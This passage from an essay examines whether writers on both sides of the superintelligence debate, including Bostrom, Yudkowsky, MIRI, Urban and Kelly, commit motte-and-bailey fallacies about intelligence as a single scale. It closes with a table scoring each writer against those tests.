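People can agree at every stage that the machine is getting larger and still disagree about whether its growth is speeding up. The same problem affects Bostrom's equation for the growth of intelligence and the leap across the human range. The parody therefore defends only the part of Reeves's case that he kept.

The joke about lamp posts also can't settle whether a machine will surpass us in every way. We know that ships are larger than people in every way because we have built them, but Kelly doubts that anyone will build a machine with such an advantage over us.

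### When nobody moves but the group seems to

Rao directed his complaint at an "AGI thought-experiment crowd", and such a complaint is understandable. Urban drew the staircase and Bostrom wrote the definition, but a reader who objects to the staircase and hears the definition in reply might think the other side has shifted its ground.

There is a case for holding the group responsible anyway. Shackel thought a doctrine's adherents could be at fault together if some advance the bailey while others shield them. The whole movement gains readers from the staircase and a reply to critics from the definition. The Future of Life Institute and Muehlhauser also endorsed Urban's series without mentioning the staircase.

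A member of the rationalist community, the online circle that grew up around Yudkowsky's and Alexander's writing, once said that people there tend to respond to criticism by saying that their standard texts already cover the point. This can seem like a motte and bailey if the criticism doesn't make them any less confident. For example, someone might reply "Bostrom says that on page 58" and then go straight back to forecasting from the diagram on page 70.

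The case against the charge is that almost any group looks evasive if we treat its members as one person. In the 2008 comments, one reader defended treating intelligence as a scalar, another said it obviously wasn't one, and a third said the metric wasn't the point. Someone arguing with all of them at once would feel that their position kept changing, although each may have held the same view throughout. Similarly, cartoonists still draw apes turning into men, though biologists gave up the ladder of evolution, and nobody accuses biologists of retreating when they explain that evolution doesn't work that way.

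Risk writers also disagree about fast takeoff, the conclusion that most depends on a single scale. Ben Garfinkel, the parody's first author, discusses the weaknesses of classic AI risk arguments, and what follows if progress is smooth, in a long interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he argues that it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast takeoff, because the arguments for one "had significant gaps". He can mock a bad objection to superintelligence and criticise a bad argument for it without contradicting himself. A critic who counted him as defending somebody else's claim of a fast takeoff would be attributing to him a view he had criticised.

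It is probably fairest to hold people answerable only for claims they endorsed or used. MIRI then has to answer for the argument it defended on Bostrom's behalf, but Bostrom doesn't have to answer for Urban's drawings. The Future of Life Institute is somewhere in between. Recommending an introduction doesn't commit the institute to every picture in it, but if it recommends a staircase drawing to beginners, it should be willing to explain what is wrong with the drawing.

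### Critics who make the opposite move

The same tests apply to critics. Kelly moves from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions (the motte), which Yudkowsky and Soares accept, to the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless (the bailey). The second claim would end the discussion of superintelligence if it were true, but the center fielder is a counterexample.

Kelly claimed both that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and these are clearly different claims. To be guilty of a motte-and-bailey, he would also have to answer the center fielder objection by saying he had only meant the first claim, and then return to the second. There is no record that he did this. Without it, he has openly drawn a bad inference, which is a lesser fault.

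He does seem to need the concept he rejects. He predicts that no one entity will do everything better than we do, which makes sense only if "better at everything" is meaningful, and an entity like that would be smarter than humans by anyone's standard. A commenter on CITP's reply has the same problem. He agrees that "smarter" is meaningless, arguing that intelligence is infinite, but then insists that machines will never be completely superior to us because they will never understand emotional motivation.

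He gives the example of a self-driving car that hit a lorry because it couldn't distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky. He compares it with a man who hits a lorry because he is thinking about the woman he is driving to see. The man's mind works differently from the car's, but it is hard to see how being distracted in this way is an advantage.

Other critics reject the single scale without dismissing AI's abilities or risks. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel call some AI abilities superhuman, and Easwaran thinks AI could cause extinction.

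### Writers against the tests

The table leaves out the second test because in every row the weak claim differs from the strong one and is easier to defend. "No record" means no known exchange bears on the test. In Kelly's row, the strong claim is that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and the weak one is that intelligence has many dimensions.

| Writer | Used the strong claim | Also made the weak claim | Fell back on it when challenged | Returned to the strong claim |
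|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reeves | Yes, to predict a leap | Yes | Yes | No, he stopped relying on the leap |
| Yudkowsky | Yes, in the 2008 diagrams | Yes, in 2025 | Not in 2008; possibly in 2025, in answer to Davis | No record since the 2025 denial |
| Bostrom | Yes, though he called his equations illustrations | Yes, in the same book | No record | No record |
| MIRI | In one comparison with Einstein | Yes | Yes, citing Bostrom's earlier caveats | In its wording, but speed alone supports the conclusion |
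| Urban | Yes, in the staircase | No record | No record | No record |
| Alexander | Yes, in the invented IQ scale | Only a warning that IQ doesn't work this way | No record | No record |
| CITP | No | Yes | Had nothing to retreat from | Had nothing to return to |
| Garfinkel and colleagues | No | Yes, through parody | Had nothing to retreat from | Had nothing to return to |
| Kelly | Yes | Yes | No record | No record |
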